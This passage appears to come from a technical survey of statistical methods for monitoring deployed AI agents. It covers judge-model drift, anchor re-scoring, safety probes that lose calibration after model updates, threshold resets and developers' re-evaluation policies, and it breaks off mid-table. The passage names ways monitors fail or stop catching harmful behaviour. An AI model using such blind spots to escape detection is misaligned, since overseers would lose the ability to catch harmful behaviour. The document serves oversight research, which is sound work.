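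The overseer can also limit which kinds of change to tolerate. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a form of conformal test martingale that adapts to mild changes in a system's inputs but raises an alarm when the relationship between inputs and correct labels changes, or when inputs are too unlike earlier ones to adapt to. Similarly, keeping separate fixed baselines for coding and browsing sessions tolerates only changes in the mix of tasks. This approach works only if the overseer can say in advance which changes are harmless. If the agent legitimately learned to handle the same task differently, that would still set off an alarm.

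## Has the AI system changed, or only the way it is scored?

A fixed baseline is useful only if new scores remain comparable with old ones. The scores often come from a language model, called a judge, which its provider may update without notice. If the flag rate doubles, the agent may be behaving worse, or the judge may have become stricter about the same behavior.

Suppose 0.4% of an agent's sessions are truly suspicious. The judge flags 75% of those and 0.7% of the harmless ones, for an overall flag rate of about 1%. If an update to the judge makes it flag 1.7% of harmless sessions, the overall rate doubles to about 2% although the agent hasn't changed. If the agent had changed instead, the share of suspicious sessions would have to more than quadruple to produce the same rise. The overall flag rate alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

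### How far a new judge can move the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score the same 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in all five pairs the average score shifted between versions by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
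| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Agreement statistics can hide such shifts. Every judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. One model became unavailable during the study, so an overseer can't count on having the old judge for comparison.

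Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 comparisons between neighboring models in two families. Only two showed a clear improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed one.

Checking only the average score can also miss a change in how a model scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient throughout. The new Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average barely moved. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each.

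### Re-scoring a fixed set of anchors

An overseer can detect a change in the judge by having it repeatedly score items that people have already scored. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li turns this idea into a monitoring method:

1. Before monitoring starts, the overseer collects a fixed set of human-scored items, called anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average difference between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline gap.
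2. The main monitor follows the judge's scores for the system's new outputs and raises an alarm if they fall.
3. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth new output, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random.
4. A second e-process tests whether the gap has moved from its baseline.
5. A guard window of W outputs turns the two alarms into a verdict. The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm. It is "judge" if the anchors raise one before the main monitor does, or no more than W outputs after it. It is "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors do not follow within W outputs.

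For scores between 0 and 1, let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score. The rescaled gap is g = (y − h + 1)/2, and g₀ is its baseline average. Each re-scoring multiplies the evidence that the judge has become stricter by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. A matching process with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge.

Suppose an update lowers the judge's scores by 0.15, which lowers g by 0.075. With λ = 1, the evidence grows by about 7.5% at each re-scoring. It reaches 100, the alarm threshold in Li's main tests, after about 64 re-scorings. At one re-scoring for every five new outputs, that takes about 320 new outputs.

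The anchors and their human scores are fixed, so the gap between the judge's score and the human score for an anchor can change only if the judge changes. If the system gets worse, only its new outputs are affected, and none of them are anchors. The probability of wrongly blaming the judge is therefore no higher than the anchor monitor's false-alarm probability, which Li set at 10%.

### Why the anchors must raise the alarm soon enough

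Wrongly blaming the system is harder to avoid. A stricter judge lowers the scores of both new outputs and anchors, so evidence of a change accumulates in both monitors at once. If the main alarm goes off more than W outputs before the anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", even though only the judge changed.

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and the judge changed after 300. In one test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring every 20 outputs, the anchor alarm typically took 420 outputs to go off, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring every five outputs, the alarm took 120 outputs, and the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs.

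Li then used the larger anchor set to test two real changes of judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.07. The method gave the verdict "judge" in all 60 runs, after a typical delay of 498 outputs. This shows that the anchors can detect a subtle change, but it is weaker evidence about attribution, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge was unlikely to trigger it. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, the method detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs and gave the verdict "none" in the other 10.

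The second change was a harder test of attribution. Li kept the same scoring model but told it to score more strictly, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15. The AI system also got worse in half of the 120 runs. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge".

| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
| 150 outputs | 102 of 120 runs | 119 of 120 runs |
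| 300 outputs | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

The stricter instructions lowered the scores of summaries further, so the anchors triggered the alarm sooner, after 205 outputs instead of 370. A wider guard window improves attribution without raising the 10% limit on wrongly attributing a change to the judge, but the overseer has to wait longer before concluding that the system itself has changed.

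The method is designed to return a verdict of "judge" when both the judge and the system have changed, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. That verdict therefore doesn't rule out a change in the system, and the overseer then has to recalibrate the judge and check the system again. The success rates also cover only two real changes of judge, since each run drew a new random stream from the same stored scores.

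Li ran two older detectors on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test, repeated at the 5% level after every re-scoring, gave false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams. A Page–Hinkley detector (a relative of CUSUM), with a threshold calibrated on drift-free streams, gave false alarms on only 8% of streams, but it also caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs. The e-process gave false alarms on 3% of drift-free streams and caught the switch in 97% of runs, not counting alarms before the change.

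### Changes that anchors can miss

Li's scores were on a graded scale, but anchors work less well for rare flags. In the opening example, the update makes the judge flag one more harmless session in every 100, so 200 harmless anchors would gain only about two flags. There would be five times as many new sessions as re-scored anchors, so the main monitor would probably raise its alarm first. Borderline sessions make better anchors, because a small change in the judge's standard can change whether they are flagged. The overseer could also re-score the whole set of anchors as soon as the main alarm goes off.

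This kind of check needs fewer items when both judges score the same ones. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 fixed essays would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

However, specially chosen anchors can exaggerate a change. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the new Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. To measure how far an update has moved the flag rate, the overseer needs results from both judges on a sample of ordinary sessions.

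An average gap can also miss changes that cancel out, as Gemma's nearly did, or that affect only one topic. Zhang and Yang therefore propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use:

1. If most scores fall on one value, or the judge barely separates good items from bad ones, the overseer should not use it.
2. If the ranking of items has changed more than it does between two runs of the same judge, the overseer should re-score the old items or keep the old judge.
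3. If only the average has moved, the overseer can adjust the scores.

The exact thresholds need more testing because they were chosen after much of the data had been seen. Even a successful adjustment can leave most of the error in place. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average score, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays.

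A judge can also become less accurate without changing if it starts to receive cases it handles badly. Frozen anchors would not reveal this. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to match human ratings of online shopping conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of conversations. In one set of runs, before the change, the rewritten instructions gave errors 54% smaller than the original instructions did. Just after the change, their errors were 8% larger than the original's. With further rewriting, they were 32% smaller by the end.

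In that experiment, the judge's maintainers immediately had a human rating for every conversation. Few overseers will have this, but they still need at least some new human labels alongside the anchors, and they need to relabel the anchors if their own standards change.

### Declines in one topic or group

A change in the system can be just as local. Li's main monitor keeps a separate e-process for each combination of topic and quality. Li simulated a mild decline in the helpfulness of creative writing alone. A monitor that pooled all six topics never detected it, even when the judge scored 30% of the outputs. The separate monitors detected it in half the runs when the judge scored 20%, and in nearly three-quarters when it scored 30%.

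Part of the reason is that the monitor tolerates a fall of 0.05 in each average, to allow for errors in the baseline. If scores fall by 0.3 in one of six equally common topics, the overall average falls by 0.05, so a pooled monitor with the same tolerance would have nothing to detect, however long it ran.

The same problem affects flag rates. Suppose an agent serves 20 equally large customer groups, each with a 1% flag rate, and the rate in one group rises to 4%. The overall rate rises only to 1.15%. With one false alarm per million sessions, a single CUSUM designed to detect that change in the pooled sessions would take about 34,000 sessions. Twenty separate CUSUMs, one per group, with the same combined false-alarm rate would need about 340 of the affected group's sessions, or 6,800 sessions overall. The pooled CUSUM is still faster when a small rise affects every group, so the overseer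 should run both the pooled and the separate CUSUMs.

The overseer can decide in advance which groups to monitor, based on the possible harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for moderating toxic comments, has a separate monitor for harmful content aimed at identity groups, because statistics for all text may dilute changes in that content. If the vulnerable groups are unknown, the overseer can search for them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether any subgroup has suffered an unacceptably large decline in performance, then look for the variables that explain it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a search for the subgroup above a minimum size whose results have changed most. The paper lists gradual declines within small patient groups as an open problem.

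### When human labels are scarce

Separate monitors also spread human labels more thinly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. They monitor the system's risk, which can be the share of its answers that are wrong. Their estimate at each step is

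R̂ = ηA + (B − ηC).

Here A is the error rate on answers without true labels, computed from their synthetic labels. B and C are error rates on the answers with true labels, B computed from the true labels and C from the synthetic ones. The number η controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels.

Suppose η is 1 and the labeling model marks 30% of 1,500 unlabeled answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, it marks 28% as wrong, while people mark 25% of the same answers as wrong. The model seems to overstate errors by 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 30% minus 3 points, or 27%.

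A and C have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the labeling model is. Updating that model does not bias the estimate either, as long as the same version labels both sets of answers. Li's main monitor also combines a cheap judge with a stronger one, but it treats the stronger judge's scores as the truth, so it still needs anchors.

The benefit of synthetic labels depends on their quality. With 15 unlabeled answers for each labeled one and the best η, they reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of about 0.94ρ², where ρ is the correlation between true and synthetic errors. The reduction is 60% if ρ is 0.8 and 23% if ρ is 0.5.

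Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled answers per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200. The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average risk since the start exceeds the normal risk by more than a set tolerance. The true average crossed this limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labeling model they tried, the alarm came at about step 450. These delays are for a monitor with up to a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, so a monitor with a lower false alarm limit would be slower.

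Averaging over the whole history accounts for part of the delay. If the risk jumped by δ at step 200 and stayed there, the average at step t had risen by only

δ(t − 200)/t.

The average reached the limit at step 280, when it reflected 29% of the jump. By then the model had been performing worse for 80 steps. At step 500, the average reflected only 60% of the jump, which also made the change harder to distinguish from noise. If the same jump had come after 2,000 normal steps, the average would have reached the limit 800 steps after the jump.

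Better synthetic labels cannot remove this part of the delay, because even a perfectly measured average would include the old steps. Zhang and colleagues use the long average to detect lasting declines rather than brief ones. An overseer who needs a faster alarm could apply the same estimator to a window of recent steps, with a threshold adjusted for repeated testing.

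## After an update, what should happen to old data and old detectors?

Many updates are unannounced, but developers know when they update their own systems and sometimes publish the dates. An overseer who knows the date can compare sessions from before and after the update without searching for the change point.

Suppose the normal flag rate is 1%, and the overseer starts a single e-process at the update, betting on a rise to 2%. An alarm threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. If the update did double the rate, the alarm comes after roughly 850 sessions on average. A CUSUM that doesn't use the update's date, with a false-alarm rate of one per million sessions, takes up to about 1,800. The single e-process works well here because it starts when the change happens.

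### Giving both versions the same prompts

A difference between sessions before and after a release may come from users, who often try new tasks on a new version. Richter, He and colleagues avoid this problem in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2025) by giving the old and new versions the same prompts. A scoring function rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test then repeats these steps:

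1. Both versions answer the next prompt. Call the old version's score b and the new version's score b′.
2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½.
3. The running evidence of a change is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
4. If the evidence reaches 20, the overseer concludes that behavior has changed. Otherwise the network trains on all the scores so far, and the test continues.

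The tolerance ε is the amount of change the overseer accepts. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the expression in parentheses averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. So the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the same 5% limit on false alarms applies.

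With ε set to zero, the test checks for any change. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saving ten altered copies of each, and measured the toxicity of the responses. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the copies closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

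A sensible value for ε is the distance produced by a change that everyone considers harmless. For toxicity, the researchers used 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as describing code. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance between prompts with and without worked examples. The test then detected a switch to a much better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts, so an alarm shows that behavior has changed but doesn't show that it has become worse.

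Detecting a change takes more prompts when flags are rare. If the flag rate rises from 1% to 2% and the two versions' flags are independent, the test takes about 1,800 prompts on average, even if it bets optimally from the start. That is about twice as many as the e-process needs when the normal rate is known, because the old version's responses add noise. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates.

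The overseer needs the old version's responses for this comparison, and the developer may withdraw that version soon after the update, so it is worth collecting them in advance. The same scorer should rate the old and new responses.

### Detectors that read internal states

Some detectors, such as activation probes, depend on the model version they were built for. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal states as input while the model processes text. It might score each prompt for how harmful the request appears. Probes take little extra compute because the model produces these states anyway, but an update can change what the states mean.

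In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two small open-weight models, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones (the "refusal probe").

Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a positive example above a negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop. The updates were mainly quantization and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which the developer can later merge into the original ones. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

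| Update | Cases | Large drop in AUC | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 cases are not fully independent, because the 720 LoRA cases come from only six fine-tuned models, each tested with many probes. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to take seriously, but the 43% figure could be quite different for other models or training data.

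The damage also varied greatly by subject. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information probes had a large drop, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. Fine-tuning a model on refusals did relatively little damage to its refusal probes, so an overseer can't assume that only the probes for the trained behavior need checking. Duan could partly predict, from facts available before the update, which probes would fail, and suggests using such predictions to decide which probes to check first.

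The updated models still contained most of the information the probes used. In 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Retraining requires labeled examples, so Duan also tried a repair called realignment, which needs none. The overseer runs the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new internal states to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped states.

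Of 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard. But recovery was nearly complete for the personal-information probes, which ended with an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of states made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching states between the two versions.

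### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

AUC measures only how a probe ranks examples. An overseer usually acts when a score passes a threshold, so the probe's false-positive and true-positive rates at that threshold matter more. Duan also recorded how many positives a probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate, but that doesn't show whether the old threshold still gives that rate after an update.

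In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold fixed while they replaced the model. Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 public updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven.

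The largest rise in false positives, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The AUC barely changed, going from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because it was flagging more prompts of every kind. At another layer of the same model, the share of safe but alarming-sounding prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%.

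The one large fall in false positives may be more worrying. After an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral 7B to the next, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level, but the share of harmful prompts the detector caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUC again hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An overseer who saw only the falling flag rate might conclude that the new version was better behaved.

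For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts at the same threshold. Harmful prompts also score 1.3 higher, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

In practice the spread of the scores can change too. If T is the threshold, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' scores after the update, the bell-curve estimate of the false-positive rate is

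1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. In a related test, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and spread. This accounted for the change in false positives to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases that they had registered in advance. Shifting the scores without stretching them did so in only 46.

None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria, but 11 had by a criterion based on the false-positive rate doubling or halving. Both can be true because a probe can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before while its old threshold gives a different false-positive rate. The AUC can also fall while the false-positive rate stays at 1%, if harmful prompts start to score lower and the scores of harmless ones don't change. An overseer therefore needs harmless prompts to check for false positives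 and labeled harmful ones to check for missed detections.

The studies also differ on how much fine-tuning damages the ranking itself. The median fall in AUC after LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's study but about 0.009 in nine fine-tuning runs by Shire and Kim. Shire and Kim used a different model, data and training tasks, and can't say which of these differences explains the gap.

Those runs also suggest that even brief training can make a threshold unreliable. After 25 training steps on examples about safety, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Longer training did not make the problem worse. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but an overseer shouldn't skip the check because an update was small or meant to improve safety.

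### Resetting the threshold

Checking and repairing the threshold requires a stored set of harmless prompts and no new labels. After an update, the overseer proceeds as follows:

1. Run the stored prompts through the new version and score them with the unchanged probe.
2. Count how many score at or above the old threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, there should be about ten.
3. If the count is far off, sort the scores and choose a new threshold that at most 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this is near the tenth-highest score.

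Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the count flagged 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly did not flag 89% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores flagged 97% of them, but correctly left only 54% of the others unflagged, since it also reacts to changes that don't affect the threshold.

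Resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in the nine cases where Shire and Kim report the result. A single reset is less precise. A threshold near the tenth-highest score from 1,000 prompts typically gives a true false-positive rate that is 0.3 percentage points too high or too low. With 5,000 prompts, the typical error is 0.14 points. If the overseer monitors the probe's score, an error of 0.3 points can look like a change in the agent, so the overseer should also estimate a new baseline flag rate after a reset.

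The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts that the probe receives in use. The overseer also has to keep their full text, because the old scores can't be used for the new version. Resetting doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. The Mistral probe with the largest rise in false positives detected 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

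Realigning a probe after an update does not reliably keep its false-positive rate on target. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, each on 27 cases, and kept the old threshold. With the more flexible map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the internal states, it missed by that much in 13 cases. An overseer who realigns a probe should still measure its false-positive rate afterwards.

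### How much should old sessions count?

Once the detectors work again, the overseer must decide whether to keep the flag rates recorded under the old version. Discarding them avoids mixing data from two systems, but the first estimates for the new version will be very noisy. Keeping them at full weight makes the estimates lag behind the new version's behavior, as a plain average does.

The power prior is a compromise that statisticians often use to bring data from earlier clinical trials into a new one. The likelihood of a flag rate p is the probability of the observed record if p were the true rate. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old record to a power a between 0 and 1:

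belief about p ∝ L_new(p) × L_old(p)ᵃ × starting belief.

For flags, this means multiplying the old counts by a. If the old version had x₀ flags in n₀ sessions and the new one has x flags in n, the estimate is

(ax₀ + x)/(an₀ + n),

ignoring the small counts that represent the starting belief. This is the same as the discounted counts used with a forgetting factor, except that the discount applies once, at the update, instead of after every session.

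The right value of a depends on how much versions tend to differ. Let τ be the typical change in the true flag rate from one version to the next, and r the variance of a single score. As a guide to the new rate, the old average has an error variance of r/n₀ from sampling and τ² from the update. It is therefore worth as much as m sessions with the new version, where r/m = r/n₀ + τ². Since a = m/n₀,

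a = 1/(1 + n₀τ²/r).

Suppose the old version had 100 flags in 10,000 sessions, and the new one has 20 in its first 1,000. The table shows the estimate for several values of a.

| Typical change between versions (τ) | Best a | Old record is worth | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 sessions | 1.09% |
| 0.1 points | 0.5 | 5,000 sessions | 1.17% |
| 0.3 points | 0.1 | 1,000 sessions | 1.50% |
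| 1 point | 0.01 | 100 sessions | 1.91% |
| Unlimited | 0 | Nothing | 2.00% |

A longer old record helps only up to a point. As n₀ grows, m approaches r/τ², which is 1,100 sessions when τ is 0.3 points, so even ten million old sessions would be worth no more than 1,100 new ones. Old data therefore matter a great deal in the first days after an update but very little a few weeks later.

A fixed a does not depend on whether the new data agree with the old. Bayesian online change-point detection can take this into account, and a known update date makes it simpler because there is only one possible change point. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that an update changes the flag rate, and expects a changed rate to be around 1%, represented by starting counts of 1 flag and 99 passes. With 20 flags in 1,000 sessions, the probability of a change rises to 84%. Weighting the pooled and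 fresh estimates by their probabilities gives a combined estimate of 1.8%. With 12 flags, the probability of a change falls to 24% and the combined estimate is 1.06%, so the method keeps most of the old record when little seems to have changed.

### Partial pooling across versions

An overseer who has watched several versions can estimate τ instead of guessing it. Partial pooling treats each version's true flag rate as a draw from a common distribution with spread τ. The estimate for a version with n sessions is

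w × its own flag rate + (1 − w) × the average over versions,

where w = τ²/(τ² + r/n).

Suppose four earlier versions had flag rates of 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.4%, each over 10,000 sessions. Their standard deviation is 0.34 percentage points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.10 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a τ of about 0.32 points. If the fifth version has 20 flags in 1,000 sessions, a rate of 2%, then w is 0.51 and the estimate is about 1.5%. If its rate is still 2% after 10,000 sessions, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 1.9%.

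Four versions give only a rough estimate of τ, which in this example could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.2 points to over 1. Partial pooling also ignores the order of the versions. If behavior is moving steadily in one direction, the latest version is a better guide than the average.

The method is most tempting when each version has little data, such as the 200 sessions per version of an agent that changes every five hours. If the versions' rates typically differ by 0.1 points, w is 0.02, so 98% of each version's estimate comes from the other versions. That is reasonable if all the versions are healthy, but if one has a serious fault, its own flags barely affect its estimate.

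An overseer should therefore use pooled estimates to describe the current rate, not to decide whether to raise an alarm. In the example, the pooled 1.5% looks less serious than the new version's own record of 20 flags in 1,000 sessions, which would be very unusual at a steady 1% rate.

### Monitors that keep learning

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of reusing old data and starting again. It studies monitors that predict whether a robot is about to fail at a task. The robots run vision-language-action models, which choose movements from camera images and written instructions. After each attempt, or episode, the monitor receives the result, success or failure.

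Their monitor keeps most of its neural network fixed and refits only the last layer after every episode. The new weights θ minimize

Σ ρᵃᵍᵉ × (average squared error in an episode) + c × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The sum runs over all past episodes, and an episode's age is the number of episodes that came after it. The discount ρ is a forgetting factor. The second term pulls the weights toward θ₀, their values before deployment, so the original training keeps its influence until enough new outcomes come in.

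In simulation, the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting, the camera position and the color of objects without giving the monitors any signal of the change. The main alternative, called detect-and-reset, refitted the whole monitor on recent episodes whenever it detected a change. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing failures from successes at the same task, measured from the 21st episode after each change.

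| Test suite | Never updated | Detect-and-reset | Continually refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Ten tasks in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Another benchmark's changes | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Original tasks, new episodes | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Original tasks, different robot model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |

The continually refitted monitor beat detect-and-reset on all five test suites and the frozen monitor on four. Detect-and-reset did worse than never updating, partly because it detected changes late. On the development suite, the detector typically reacted 17 episodes after a change, and each condition lasted only 60 episodes. But even at the exact moment of each change, returning the last layer to its original weights made the continually refitted monitor worse on every test suite.

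Jadhav and colleagues then replayed 434 recorded runs of four models on real robot arms, with switches to a new task and a new model version. After a switch, the continually refitted monitor had an average AUC of 0.656, compared with 0.613 for a monitor reset at the right moment and 0.536 for one that never changed. It did no better than the unchanged monitor in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor.

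This is good evidence for reusing old data when new labels are scarce, but it barely tests forgetting. The discount was 0.999 on every suite, so an episode kept 94% of its weight after 60 more episodes. Removing the discount changed the AUC by at most 0.004. Signs of an approaching failure probably carry over between tasks more than a flag rate does between versions. An overseer with millions of sessions per version would also gain much less from old data.

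Continual learning made the monitor worse when nothing had changed. On the first real task, before any switch, the refitted monitor's AUC was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one.

The alarm threshold also adjusted itself, using the same rule as the self-calibrating monitor that Atarmla analyzed, except that it moved only after successful episodes. On the development suite, the monitor flagged 94% of failures by the end of the episode, with an 8% false-alarm rate. When the researchers let the threshold move after every episode, the failures themselves raised it, and the monitor flagged only 29% of them. Resetting a probe's threshold on harmless prompts follows the same principle, because only examples known to be harmless determine what counts as a false alarm. An overseer of a language model can rarely label every session as harmless or not, so a stored set of harmless examples is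 more valuable there.

### What developers say triggers a new evaluation

Frontier developers have their own rules for when to re-evaluate a changed model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to addressing further training directly. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its safety report as appropriate if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. One example is a model whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training". OpenAI also says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed, but doesn't promise to do so every time. Every six months, it decides whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. It considers an update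 unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) relies mainly on a schedule. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also produce one for a model in internal use within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

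Fixed schedules can be hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy changelog that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Parts of the assessment take place at various points before and after deployment. The company published a newer version of the framework in April 2026.

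Evaluations tied to releases can also miss changes during development. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it wanted evaluations it could run more often because it was improving models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

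The triggers at OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on the developer's judgment that capabilities or risks have changed materially. An update can leave both about the same and still raise a probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, or make an old flag rate useless as a baseline. An overseer therefore needs to run its own checks after smaller changes too. Running 1,000 stored prompts through a new version takes so little compute that the overseer can do it after every change to the weights. Comparing responses to a fixed set of prompts over time can also reveal the effects of new instructions or tools.

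## Can a monitor catch drift within a single conversation?

A model's behavior can also drift within one conversation as the transcript grows, even though its weights and instructions stay the same. An overseer who records one score per session learns of this drift only after the session ends. To catch it sooner, the overseer has to score every turn (a user message and the reply to it).

A single conversation gives a monitor little data. It may have a few dozen turns, while the detectors in earlier sections needed hundreds or thousands of sessions. The right baseline is also unclear. The conversation's early turns seem the natural choice, but drift may already have begun by then.

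### Accuracy over 100 turns

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured this kind of drift in dialogues of 100 turns. In each turn, a simulated user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. A program computed each correct answer. Şenol adjusted the difficulty for each of three models and ran 30 dialogues per model. There were two versions, in which the model saw either the full transcript or just the latest message with a correct summary of the current state.

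| Model | Full transcript, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

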